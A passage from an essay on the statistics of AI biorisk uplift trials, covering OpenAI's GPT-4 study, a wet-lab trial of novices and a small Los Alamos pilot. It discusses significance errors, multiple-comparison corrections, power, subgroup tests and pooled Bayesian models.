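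| | Estimate | Interval if s = 1 | Interval if s = 1.5 | Interval if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' uplift | 0.88 | 0.33 to 1.43 | 0.05 to 1.71 | −0.23 to 1.99 |
| Students' uplift | 0.25 | −0.30 to 0.80 | −0.58 to 1.08 | −0.86 to 1.36 |
| Difference | 0.63 | −0.15 to 1.41 | −0.55 to 1.81 | −0.94 to 2.20 |

With s = 1.5, the students' interval extends to 1.08 points, which is more than the experts' estimated gain, so the data do not show that students gained nothing. The interval for the difference between the groups includes zero (p = 0.29), so the data do not show that experts gained more than students. They also do not show that the groups benefited equally, since experts could have gained 1.8 points more.

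These conclusions hold under a fairly wide range of assumptions about s. The difference would become significant only if s were below 0.8, which would require participants within a cell to have very similar scores. A rough upper limit on s comes from a footnote in which OpenAI states that the uplift in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. Its tests were one-sided at the 5% level, so s must have been below about 1.85 if the footnote refers to the experts, or below about 1.7 if it refers to all 100 participants together. An s of 1.5 is compatible with both.

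The footnote could also mean that the uplift was significant in each group separately. An uplift of only 0.25 among 50 students would be significant only if s were below about 0.53, and then the difference in uplift between experts and students would be significant too. This reading is hard to believe, because the experts' uplift would be nearly six standard errors from zero, and it would be surprising if none of the individual task results had survived the correction.

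OpenAI wrote that, with 100 participants, the study could detect only very large effects. With s = 1.5, it had 80% power to detect a true uplift of about 1.2 points within one group, or a difference between groups of about 1.7 points. A trial would need about 710 people to have the same power to detect a difference between groups of 0.63 points.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to a trial of that size. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, so paying 355 experts for five-hour sessions would cost less than $180,000, although vetting, supervision and grading would add a lot. OpenAI had another reason to keep the sample small. Everyone who takes part learns something about biological threats, and each new trial, by any developer, adds to their number. OpenAI gave each task a different biological agent and process so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan.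 An organiser who wants seven times as many participants has to decide whether the extra precision justifies teaching this material to hundreds more people, which is a good reason to try the more efficient designs in the previous section first.

### Significant in one group but not the other

If s was 1.5 and we ignore the correction, the experts' uplift was significant (p = 0.04) and the students' was not (p = 0.56). Concluding from this that GPT-4 helped experts and not students would be a mistake, which Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern named in the title of their 2006 paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

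Their example has two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is clearly significant, and the smaller is only 1 standard error from zero. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14, so the two effects could easily be equal. They also discuss research on whether men with more older siblings are more likely to be gay. The number of older brothers was a significant predictor and the number of older sisters was not, but the two effects did not differ significantly.

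The problem also occurs with results far from the threshold. In a blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The corresponding estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either estimate, so the difference is only 1.08 times its standard error.

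The mistake is also common outside AI. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* describes researchers who want to show that training changes brain activity more in one kind of mouse than in another. They report a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other, but they don't report the interaction, which would test whether the two effects differ.

Comparing which results are significant can lead readers to see differences between groups that aren't there. Some readers instead check whether the two groups' confidence intervals overlap, but they will miss some real differences. An article in The Psychologist explains that when the two effects are independent, the combined width of the separate intervals is usually about 40% greater than the width of the interval for their difference. With s = 1.5, the experts' and students' intervals would stop overlapping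 only if the uplifts were 1.66 points apart, but a proper test would find a gap of 1.18 points significant.

Aspirin is a well-known precedent from medicine. As the story is usually told, early results showed a significant reduction in strokes among men but not women, and many doctors concluded that aspirin did not work in women. Doctors now accept that it helps prevent further strokes in both sexes. *Aspirin in the primary and secondary prevention of vascular disease* (2009), which analyses individual patients' data from many randomised trials, starts from the position that low-dose aspirin has a "definite and substantial net benefit" for many people who already have vascular disease, and does not limit this to men.

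Aspirin's benefit is modest, so a subgroup analysis could easily have missed it. *Effects of aspirin on risk and severity of early recurrent stroke* (Rothwell, Algra and colleagues, 2016) cites a 13% reduction in the long-term risk of another stroke. Suppose that 10% of untreated women have another stroke during a trial and aspirin lowers this to 8.7%. A trial with 1,000 women, half of them on aspirin, would have only about an 11% chance of a significant result. It would need nearly 8,000 women in each arm to have an 80% chance.

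Because of this mistake, women who would have benefited from aspirin might not have received it. A developer who made the same mistake and decided that GPT-4 helps only experts might aim its safeguards at experts and overlook misuse by students.

Once people accept a difference between groups, they start to explain it. The OpenAI study did not establish that experts gained more than students, but a commenter under an essay about it said that experts had gained more than amateurs and found this unsurprising, because users have to bring their own understanding to the system. That explanation may be right, and many people find the same with programming. But if students had gained more, an equally good explanation would have been that experts already knew most of what the model could tell them.

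### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI ran a separate test for each combination of five metrics, five tasks and two groups, which makes 50 tests. If the tests were independent and GPT-4 had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 92%. Gelman and two colleagues list subgroup effects and programmes with many outcomes among the places where this problem of multiple comparisons arises, and OpenAI's study had both.

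The Bonferroni correction deals with the problem by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. The threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001 if the correction covers all 50 tests, or to 0.005 if it covers only the ten tests of accuracy. No result in the study was significant at the corrected threshold. But OpenAI added in footnote C that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

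Readers interpreted this footnote differently. It is attached to a sentence about the two groups' separate uplifts but refers to "this difference", in the singular. The Verge, in a passage quoted in the blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, took it to mean that GPT-4 gave all participants a significant advantage overall.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought the footnote should have been the main result. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to an LLM makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once. He called the correction needless and the reverse of p-hacking, because it led OpenAI to underreport a result that should count as significant, though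 he thought this was probably inadvertent.

The correction for multiple tests certainly reduced the study's power. If GPT-4 truly raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on every task, s is 1.5, and scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.3, a single uncorrected test of the experts' total accuracy would have had about 67% power. Under the same assumptions, a test of one task would have had about 12% power with a correction for ten tests, and about 4% with a correction for 50. Splitting the data by task also reduced power, because it lost the benefit of averaging five scores per person.

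It is still reasonable to correct for multiple comparisons. Total accuracy is an obvious outcome, but so are total completeness and the number of people who pass a dangerous threshold, and OpenAI doesn't identify any of them as the primary outcome in its write-up. A reader who picks total accuracy after seeing the results has chosen the metric with the largest uplift among experts. With s = 1.5, the experts' one-sided p-value for total accuracy is about 0.02. This is significant if total accuracy was the only planned test, but not if OpenAI would have given equal attention to totals on all five metrics, because the threshold would then be 0.01.

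Marcus is right that OpenAI should have planned a single test of whether access improves accuracy. The task-by-task results could have followed as secondary findings, corrected for multiple comparisons. Marcus recommended much the same for a follow-up, with more experts and one preregistered test. But nobody appears to have chosen the test for the existing study in advance, so its result is better described as suggestive than as significant.

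OpenAI's own comments are closer to Marcus's position than its headline was. It observed that many statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives, but that in a test of model risk a false negative may be much worse, because a warning system that misses real dangers is not reliable. It also stressed that significance had limited value in this case. Oddly, OpenAI still used one of the most conservative corrections available and reported the outcome as the finding.

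Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing on the same side. The chance of five heads is one in 32. But the five results aren't independent, because the same people attempted every task. If the experts given GPT-4 were by chance slightly better biologists, they would tend to do better on everything. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, all five differences would favour GPT-4 by chance about one time in ten.

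Marcus also pointed to the task where the ratio looked most alarming. One of 25 experts reached the threshold without GPT-4 and four of 25 did with it, which he presented as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33, so the result is compatible with GPT-4 halving the chance of success or multiplying it by about 33.

Marcus and Walsh both suggest that the same differences might have been significant in a larger study. That is true, but while a larger study would reliably have given narrower intervals, it would also have produced new estimates of the differences, and these could have been smaller.

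Removing the correction does not make the difference between experts and students significant, because the interaction has a p-value of 0.29 even without it. Marcus drew his contrast from the threshold results, concluding that non-experts were not much of a worry but that experts really did seem to be helped. He rightly objects to treating a non-significant result as reassurance about GPT-4, yet he is fairly reassured about students by the same kind of evidence.

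### Different models for different groups

The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so even a significant interaction would not have shown that expertise caused the difference. OpenAI gave the students the standard version, which often refuses dangerous requests. It gave the experts a research-only version that answered such requests directly, and for security reasons did not let the students use it. The gap of 0.63 points therefore combines any effect of expertise with any effect of removing refusals.

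OpenAI observed that students with the standard model spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', although these figures include a few technical errors. Using GPT-4 to classify the responses showed a smaller gap, with 28 refusals or errors among students and 17 among experts. The research-only model also differed in ways unrelated to safety. For instance, it wrote longer lists, with 18 items instead of 10 in one example, which may have helped on a scale that rewards including every step.

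These differences probably increased the experts' uplift relative to the students', but other differences may have reduced it. About half the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did, so the students may have been better at getting useful answers. OpenAI found no effect of previous experience on accuracy, but warned that its samples were too small to be conclusive.

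The experts were also supervised more closely than the students. They worked at a secure site without their phones, while a proctor watched their screens for rule violations. If a few students in the internet-only cell used a chatbot despite the ban, the students' measured uplift would be too small. There is no evidence that they did, but OpenAI could rule this out more confidently for the experts.

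The two groups were also more alike than the words "expert" and "student" would lead one to expect. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so it declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. Many readers drew such conclusions anyway. Some readers of the charts also thought that, with only the internet, experts had done little better than students. If they were right, either the tasks did not depend much on a biology PhD or the scores were too noisy to show that they did. In both cases the study was poorly suited to detecting an effect of expertise.

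More participants would not have solved any of these problems. With 7,000 people, OpenAI would have had a very precise estimate, but still of the difference between experts with an unrestricted model and students with a restricted one. Randomisation protects only the comparison within each group, where chance alone decided who had GPT-4. Researchers cannot randomly assign who has a PhD, so when they compare experts with students, they have to keep everything else the same themselves.

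OpenAI later removed the most serious confound in its study for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) by randomly assigning both experts and novices to one of three conditions: the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. This design allows a comparison of experts and novices who used the same version, and a separate measure of the effect of refusals within each group. Novices' pass rates, as read from the card's chart, rose from roughly 20–30% with the internet to 50–70% with the model's help. However, six groups need more participants than four. A developer that can recruit enough people for only four would do better to use the same version for experts and novices, choosing the unrestricted or the standard model depending on which one it intends to make a decision about.

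### How the result travelled

OpenAI's summary was cautious, but most of that caution was lost when others repeated it. Quartz reported that GPT-4 "doesn’t pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats, although it added that this did not put anyone in the clear. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, said the study "found no statistically significant uplift in threat actor capability", without mentioning that this result depends on the correction. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* is more careful, reporting "at most mild uplift" that was not significant after correction. Neither paper's summary gives the two uplifts or any interval, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed.

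The two publications also differ on another trial, Anthropic's test of Claude 3. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists it as "minor uplift" of unclear significance, and the later table lists it as no significant uplift. Both could accurately describe the same data.

Developers still make this kind of inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a pre-launch version of the Beam model helped novices plan a biological task more than another model, Kimi K3, did. It acknowledges that the result was not significant, that the sample was small and that there was a significant outlier. From this, the report says it can "only conclude" that neither model offers novices material uplift. A small sample with an outlier justifies only the weaker conclusion that the trial could not show whether the models offer such uplift.

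The conclusion in 2024 that AI helps experts but not beginners would have been a poor guide to later results on computer-based tasks. Zhang's novices, who had newer models and up to 13 hours for the longest problems, outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that included expert scores. This doesn't show that OpenAI's students benefited from GPT-4, since the models, tasks and time allowed were all different. But the students' 2024 result was not evidence that AI couldn't help people like them.

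## Reading a null result from a laboratory trial of novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself, rather than write answers to questions as OpenAI's participants did. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

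The comparison between the two arms looks sound. The researchers registered the primary outcome in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm reported using an LLM during the study, while people in the LLM arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The main difficulty is working out how large an effect the null result rules out.

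### The primary outcome

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. In the LLM arm, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The p-value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test of whether the LLM arm did better, so it is not directly comparable with the two-sided p-values that most trials report. It is high because the LLM arm did slightly worse.

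The interval is compatible with LLM access cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. With only nine successes, the estimate depends on a few individuals. If two more people in the LLM arm had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

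The same data are more conclusive when expressed as a difference between rates. The LLM arm's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The researchers had planned for an increase of 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. The trial is therefore good evidence against an increase of that size, at least for novices like these with eight weeks to work. In proportional terms, the planned increase was 2.15-fold, and the trial is much weaker evidence against that because the interval for the risk ratio includes 2.15.

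### How rare successes removed the power

Hong and colleagues based their sample size on pilot simulations. At the planned rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power, and they recruited enough. They had expected about 45 people to complete the core tasks, but only nine did.

The precision of a risk ratio depends mostly on the number of successes. The variance of its logarithm is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two arms, with a small correction for the size of each arm. The planned success rates imply about 31 and 14 successes, which give a standard error of 0.28 after the correction. The trial had only 4 and 5 successes, which give a standard error of 0.65. At the planned rates, the top of the confidence interval would have been about three times the bottom, but it was 11 times as high.

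Few participants completed all three tasks, because a single failure ruled that out and two of the tasks were much harder than expected. In the internet arm, 55% of participants succeeded at cell culture (the planners had assumed 53%), 18% at molecular cloning (58.5% assumed) and 12% at virus production (42% assumed). The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Five of the nine people in the internet arm who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, whereas fewer than two would have been expected to if skill at cloning were unrelated to skill at the other tasks.

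Others shared the planners' optimism. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to forecast the results. The last column below gives the approximate power of a trial of this size if each pair of rates had been right.

| Source of the rates | Internet arm | LLM arm | Power |
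|---|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 76% |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 45% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

The superforecasters came closest, though the groups were small. If the researchers had seen those forecasts while planning the trial, they would have had reason to doubt that 150 people were enough. Anyone designing a similar trial could collect such forecasts first, which would take little effort compared with eight weeks in a laboratory.

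After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the 6.6% completion rate observed in the internet arm. They report 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The odds ratio is the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in the LLM arm divided by the odds in the internet arm. Odds ratios of 2 and 3 would therefore mean completion rates of about 12% and about 17% in the LLM arm.

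Even these figures are probably a little generous. Because successes were rare, the researchers replaced their planned test with Fisher's exact test, which is stricter with small counts. With five successes in the internet arm, the LLM arm would have needed 13 for a significant result.

The rare successes are only part of the explanation. The trial was designed to detect a large benefit, since the planned rates correspond to an odds ratio of 2.9. Even if 18.8% of the internet arm had finished as planned, the trial would have had only about 57% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, so it would often have missed a moderate benefit.

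At the observed completion rate, a trial would need about 320 people per arm for 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He thinks finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Giving participants more time, or choosing tasks that more of them can finish, may be easier than recruiting four times as many people.

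### Power calculated after the fact

Researchers often calculate power after a trial to help explain a null result. They usually assume that the observed effect is the true one, and some statistical software prints the resulting "observed power" automatically.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show why observed power only restates the p-value. In a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, let z be the estimate divided by its standard error, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The p-value is 1 − Φ(z), and the observed power is 1 − Φ(1.645 − z). Anyone who knows the p-value can therefore calculate z, and then the observed power, without knowing anything else about the trial.

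The next table applies this formula to the p-values that Hong and colleagues report, treating them as if they came from such a test.

| Outcome | Internet arm | LLM arm | p | Observed power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 | 47% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 | 22% |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 | 14% |
| Basic pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.329 | 11% |
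| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 | 1% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 | 1% |

Of the outcomes in the table, cell culture has the strongest evidence that LLMs helped, although the result was not significant. It also has the highest observed power. People who use observed power argue that a null result is more convincing when power was high, so they would have to treat cell culture as the best evidence in the table that LLMs have no effect. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the power approach paradox.

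The other method calculates power for an effect chosen independently of the result, as Hong and colleagues did with odds ratios of 2 and 3. That power depends on the number of participants and on how often people succeed without AI, but not on the observed difference between the two arms, so it does not restate the p-value. Two trials could both report p = 0.759 while one had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and the other had 95%.

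The power estimate is only as reliable as the completion rate it is based on. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, and over that range the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 rises from roughly 20% to 50%.

Hoenig and Heisey also warn against treating a trial's power to detect a given effect as evidence that the effect is absent. In the first invented trial, the novices' confidence interval included an uplift of 20 points even though the trial had 94% power to detect it. So 73% power does not justify 73% confidence that the odds ratio is below 3. Power describes the design, and is useful for planning the next trial or showing that this one could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

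### What the subgroup tests could have found

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some novices benefited more than others, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. None of the tests was significant (p = 0.27 for prior biology experience, 0.12 for prior experience with LLMs, and 0.90 for non-verbal reasoning). They concluded that the analyses identified "no subgroups showing substantially different treatment effects".

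A calculation that is not in the paper roughly shows what such tests could have found. Suppose the researchers had split each arm in half at the median level of experience. That makes four cells of about 38 people each, with success rates of about 55% without an LLM and 69% with one. The interaction is then the odds ratio for LLM access in one half divided by the odds ratio in the other.

The variance of the logarithm of the ratio of the two halves' odds ratios is the sum of 1/successes + 1/failures over the four cells. This is about 0.455, so the standard error is about 0.67. For 80% power, the true logarithm must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which means one half's odds ratio must be about 6.6 times the other's.

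The table shows this as success rates, assuming that both halves would succeed 55% of the time without an LLM and that the average benefit equals the one observed in the trial.

| True ratio of odds ratios | Success with an LLM, half that benefits more | Success with an LLM, half that benefits less | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 61% | 18% |
| 4 | 82% | 52% | 54% |
| 6.6 | 85% | 46% | 80% |

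In the first row, one half gains about 20 percentage points and the other gains 6. Most people would call those effects substantially different, but a trial like this would miss the difference more than four times out of five. It would have a good chance of detecting an interaction only if LLM access helped one half enormously and harmed the other.

The researchers used participants' full scores, which is somewhat better than splitting them at the median. Each ratio is the factor by which the odds ratio for LLM access is multiplied when a score rises by one standard deviation, so a ratio below 1 means that people with higher scores benefited less. The last column is calculated from the published intervals.

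| Characteristic | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval | Ratio needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 2.7 |
| Prior LLM experience | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 2.8 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 3.5 |

The interval is consistent with an odds ratio for LLM access that is anywhere from about half to almost nine times as large for a participant one standard deviation below the average in biology experience as for a participant one standard deviation above it. The paper's conclusion is correct if it means that the tests found no difference, but the tests were too imprecise to show that there was none.

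Of the three characteristics, reasoning has the widest interval, so its high p-value (p = 0.90) doesn't show that it matters least. The p-value means only that the estimate happened to fall close to 1. The interval is wide partly because of missing data, since the reasoning test came at the end of the study and only 127 participants took it.

The odds ratios linking higher reasoning scores to success at cell culture were practically the same in the two arms (1.95 and 1.84), but the association was significant in the internet arm (p = 0.020) and not in the LLM arm (p = 0.075). Concluding from this difference in significance that LLMs make reasoning ability less important would be an example of the mistake described in the previous section.

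Hong and colleagues are less careful in interpreting how much people used the models. They write that participants who used LLMs more "did not perform better", and take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But heavier users did perform somewhat better. Each standard deviation of extra use was associated with an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The amount of use was also not randomly assigned, and people who are struggling may ask for more help.

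There is a dispute about what the trial measured. In his post for METR, Righetti suggests that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, since many participants may be slow to learn how to use them well. He notes that 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, though he accepts that more data is needed to know whether images help. The trial cannot settle the dispute.

All of these comparisons are between novices. Participants averaged below 5 on a 30-point scale of biology experience, and 84% scored 10 or less. Even a very precise test would have compared people who had done almost no laboratory work with people who had done a little, and could not have supported a claim about experts.

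### What the pooled model adds

Nine successes are too few to show much, but the trial recorded 279 across all five tasks, 150 in the LLM arm and 129 in the internet arm. Hong and colleagues used these in a Bayesian model that they fitted after seeing the data. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different effects are beforehand, and updates it with the results. Its 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, provided the model and the prior are right.

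In this model, each participant has a level of skill, and each task has its own difficulty and its own effect of LLM access. The model treats the five effects as draws from one distribution, an approach called partial pooling. The estimates for tasks with few successes therefore also use information from the other tasks, which moves them towards the average.

The statistical model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The LLM arm did better on four of the five tasks, so under the model, its slightly lower completion rate on the full sequence is mostly due to chance. This is reasonable with only four successes against five, but it means the estimate comes largely from tasks other than the primary outcome.

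The researchers also used the model to predict the effect on a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, so the paper contains three estimates that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| One hypothetical new task, from the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

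The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence. One is a confidence limit for completing the whole sequence, calculated from nine successes. The other is a credible limit for a single task that nobody attempted, calculated from all five tasks and a set of assumptions. Quoting "no more than 2.62-fold" without saying which limit is meant makes it look as though two analyses agree. Active Site gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for "the average novice", which appears to be the middle row.

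A limit for a typical task also does not apply to every individual task. In cell culture, 55% of the internet arm succeeded, so LLM access could not have multiplied the success rate by 2.62 without pushing it above 100%.

The most important assumption is that the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimates for the others. This is open to some doubt, because the LLMs gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Partial pooling allows the effects to differ, but five tasks provide little information about how much they differ, so the estimates depend partly on the prior. A version of the model that treated the tasks' effects as unrelated predicted the data almost as well (a score of −310.8, compared with −309.0), so the data provide little evidence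 for pooling. The researchers found that the different versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anything that helped with the first task gave more people a chance at the second. Among those who passed cell culture, about 26% in the LLM arm and 21% in the internet arm went on to produce the virus, which is a smaller gap than the one between 18% and 12%. This comparison is also less reliable, because the people who passed were no longer a randomised group.

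The pooled model is the paper's most informative analysis of the average effect across tasks. It makes a modest benefit look more likely than none, with an 85.5% probability that the effect on a typical task is positive. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that LLMs "did not substantially increase" the completion of complex procedures, but all three intervals in the table include a doubling, which many people would consider substantial.

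### Progress through the steps

The main analysis counts a person who fails at the last step of a task the same as one who never started. To capture partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The share of participants who reached a step was higher in the LLM arm than in the control arm for every step except the final one in molecular cloning, or 21 of the 22. Active Site reports 16 of 17 steps, apparently because it counts only the three core tasks.

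The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because the results, like the five tasks in Marcus's coin-toss argument, are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead for one arm tends to persist.

The researchers therefore fitted an ordinal regression for each task, with each person's furthest step as the outcome. The probability that LLM access helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. With weak priors, these probabilities are roughly equivalent to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04, which is suggestive evidence of a benefit.

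The method assumes proportional odds, meaning that LLM access multiplies the odds of getting past each step by the same amount. If an LLM mostly helps people get started, the statistical model will average that help over the whole task and may suggest a benefit at the end that does not exist. This problem might apply to molecular cloning, where the LLM arm led at every step except the one that counted as success.

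The early steps also measure activity more than skill. The first was starting the task, which participants reported themselves, and in three of the tasks the second was requesting materials, correct or not. In molecular cloning, the LLM arm made its first requests sooner than the internet arm but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. The preregistered milestones came later in each task and are probably a better guide. The LLM arm did better on three of these four milestones and about the same on the other, but none of the differences was significant.

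Cell culture showed the strongest sign of a benefit. The LLM arm succeeded about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with LLM access and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). That second result would not remain significant after correction for the four secondary outcomes, and excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that randomisation provides. But it suggests that the trial could detect an effect on a task that about half the participants could finish.

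### Whether small trials should test at all

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that trials like these should not aim for statistical power. It reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had internet access, and the other five had internet access and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. Each had up to two attempts at a common three-day procedure with bacteria, and staff helped anyone who got stuck.

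The intervals below are not in the paper. They use the same method as the interval for the difference between rates in the larger trial.

| Outcome | Internet | ChatGPT and internet | Difference, 95% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −16 to 73 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −31 to 60 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −32 to 60 |

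With five people per group, even a one-sided test could be significant only if the groups differed by at least four successes. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study lacked power and describe the results as consistent with uplift. The results are also consistent with ChatGPT making people perform considerably worse.

They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that uplift is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They also think that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes and how they use the AI system, and treat those observations as being as important as the success rates.

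While developing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and volunteers found these features distracting. One clear observation is enough to establish that such problems can occur, without a statistical test. The larger trial is also more useful because it recorded what participants asked the models and where the answers went wrong.

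But most questions about uplift concern how often something happens or how much it changes, and a description of that needs an interval just as much as a test does. "Three of five finished with ChatGPT, and one of five without" accurately describes ten people. If a reader applies it to novices in general, it also needs the interval for the difference, which runs from −16 to 73 percentage points. Variation between people is a reason to report that interval, because it is one of the main causes of the uncertainty. Hoenig and Heisey also want researchers to rely less on testing for no difference, and they recommend confidence intervals for this purpose.

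Researchers who observe no uplift should still report a confidence interval. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the group with AI access should have about 1/p people, where p is the chance that a determined attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, enough to detect successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But at that rate, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no case. If researchers saw none, they could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 3%. With five people, the limit is 45%. The rule also treats 100 people trying once as equivalent to one person trying 100 times, although the one person would learn from each failure.

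Their advice on choosing a task carries a related risk. They recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a trial cannot show much uplift if most of the control group succeeds anyway. Their own task was too easy by this standard. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 93% of the internet arm could not complete the core sequence, and it was almost as hard with LLM access. A very hard task works well if AI makes a dramatic difference, but if the difference is moderate, both groups will mostly fail and the researchers will have little to compare unless they also record partial progress.

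Romero-Severson and colleagues partly concede the point about size. They write that, all else being equal, a larger study is more likely to capture important interactions between people and AI, and they propose large trials run jointly by several organisations. Their claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer is harder to accept. Meta had already cited a non-significant uplift study when it judged the risk of releasing Llama 3, and a developer deciding whether to release a model will use whatever figures a small trial provides, with or without an uncertainty interval.

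## Choosing the smallest uplift that would matter

A developer that reports "no meaningful uplift" is claiming that any uplift is below some margin, the smallest uplift that would matter, even if it never states that margin. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the pooled model's upper limit for the increase in success on a typical task was 2.62-fold. This could reassure a safety team that would worry only about a tripling, but not one that would worry about a doubling. No result can support or contradict the developer's claim until somebody sets the margin.

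Researchers can't avoid choosing a margin by setting it at zero, because every estimate has an interval around it and no trial can exclude every uplift above zero. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, even a trial of 10,000 people would leave an upper bound 0.8 points above its estimate.

Setting the margin after seeing the results doesn't work either, because a researcher could place it just above the upper bound of the confidence interval, and any null result would pass. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to set thresholds for practical significance before the analysis, taking into account the usual performance in the field, the scale of use and how critical the task is. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues for triggers that laboratories commit to in advance,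 which would leave less room for "motivated reasoning after seeing the results".

A margin of "twofold" is incomplete without an outcome, a scale and a group of people. It is easiest to settle these first, then the number, and then the tolerated error rates.

### The outcome and the scale

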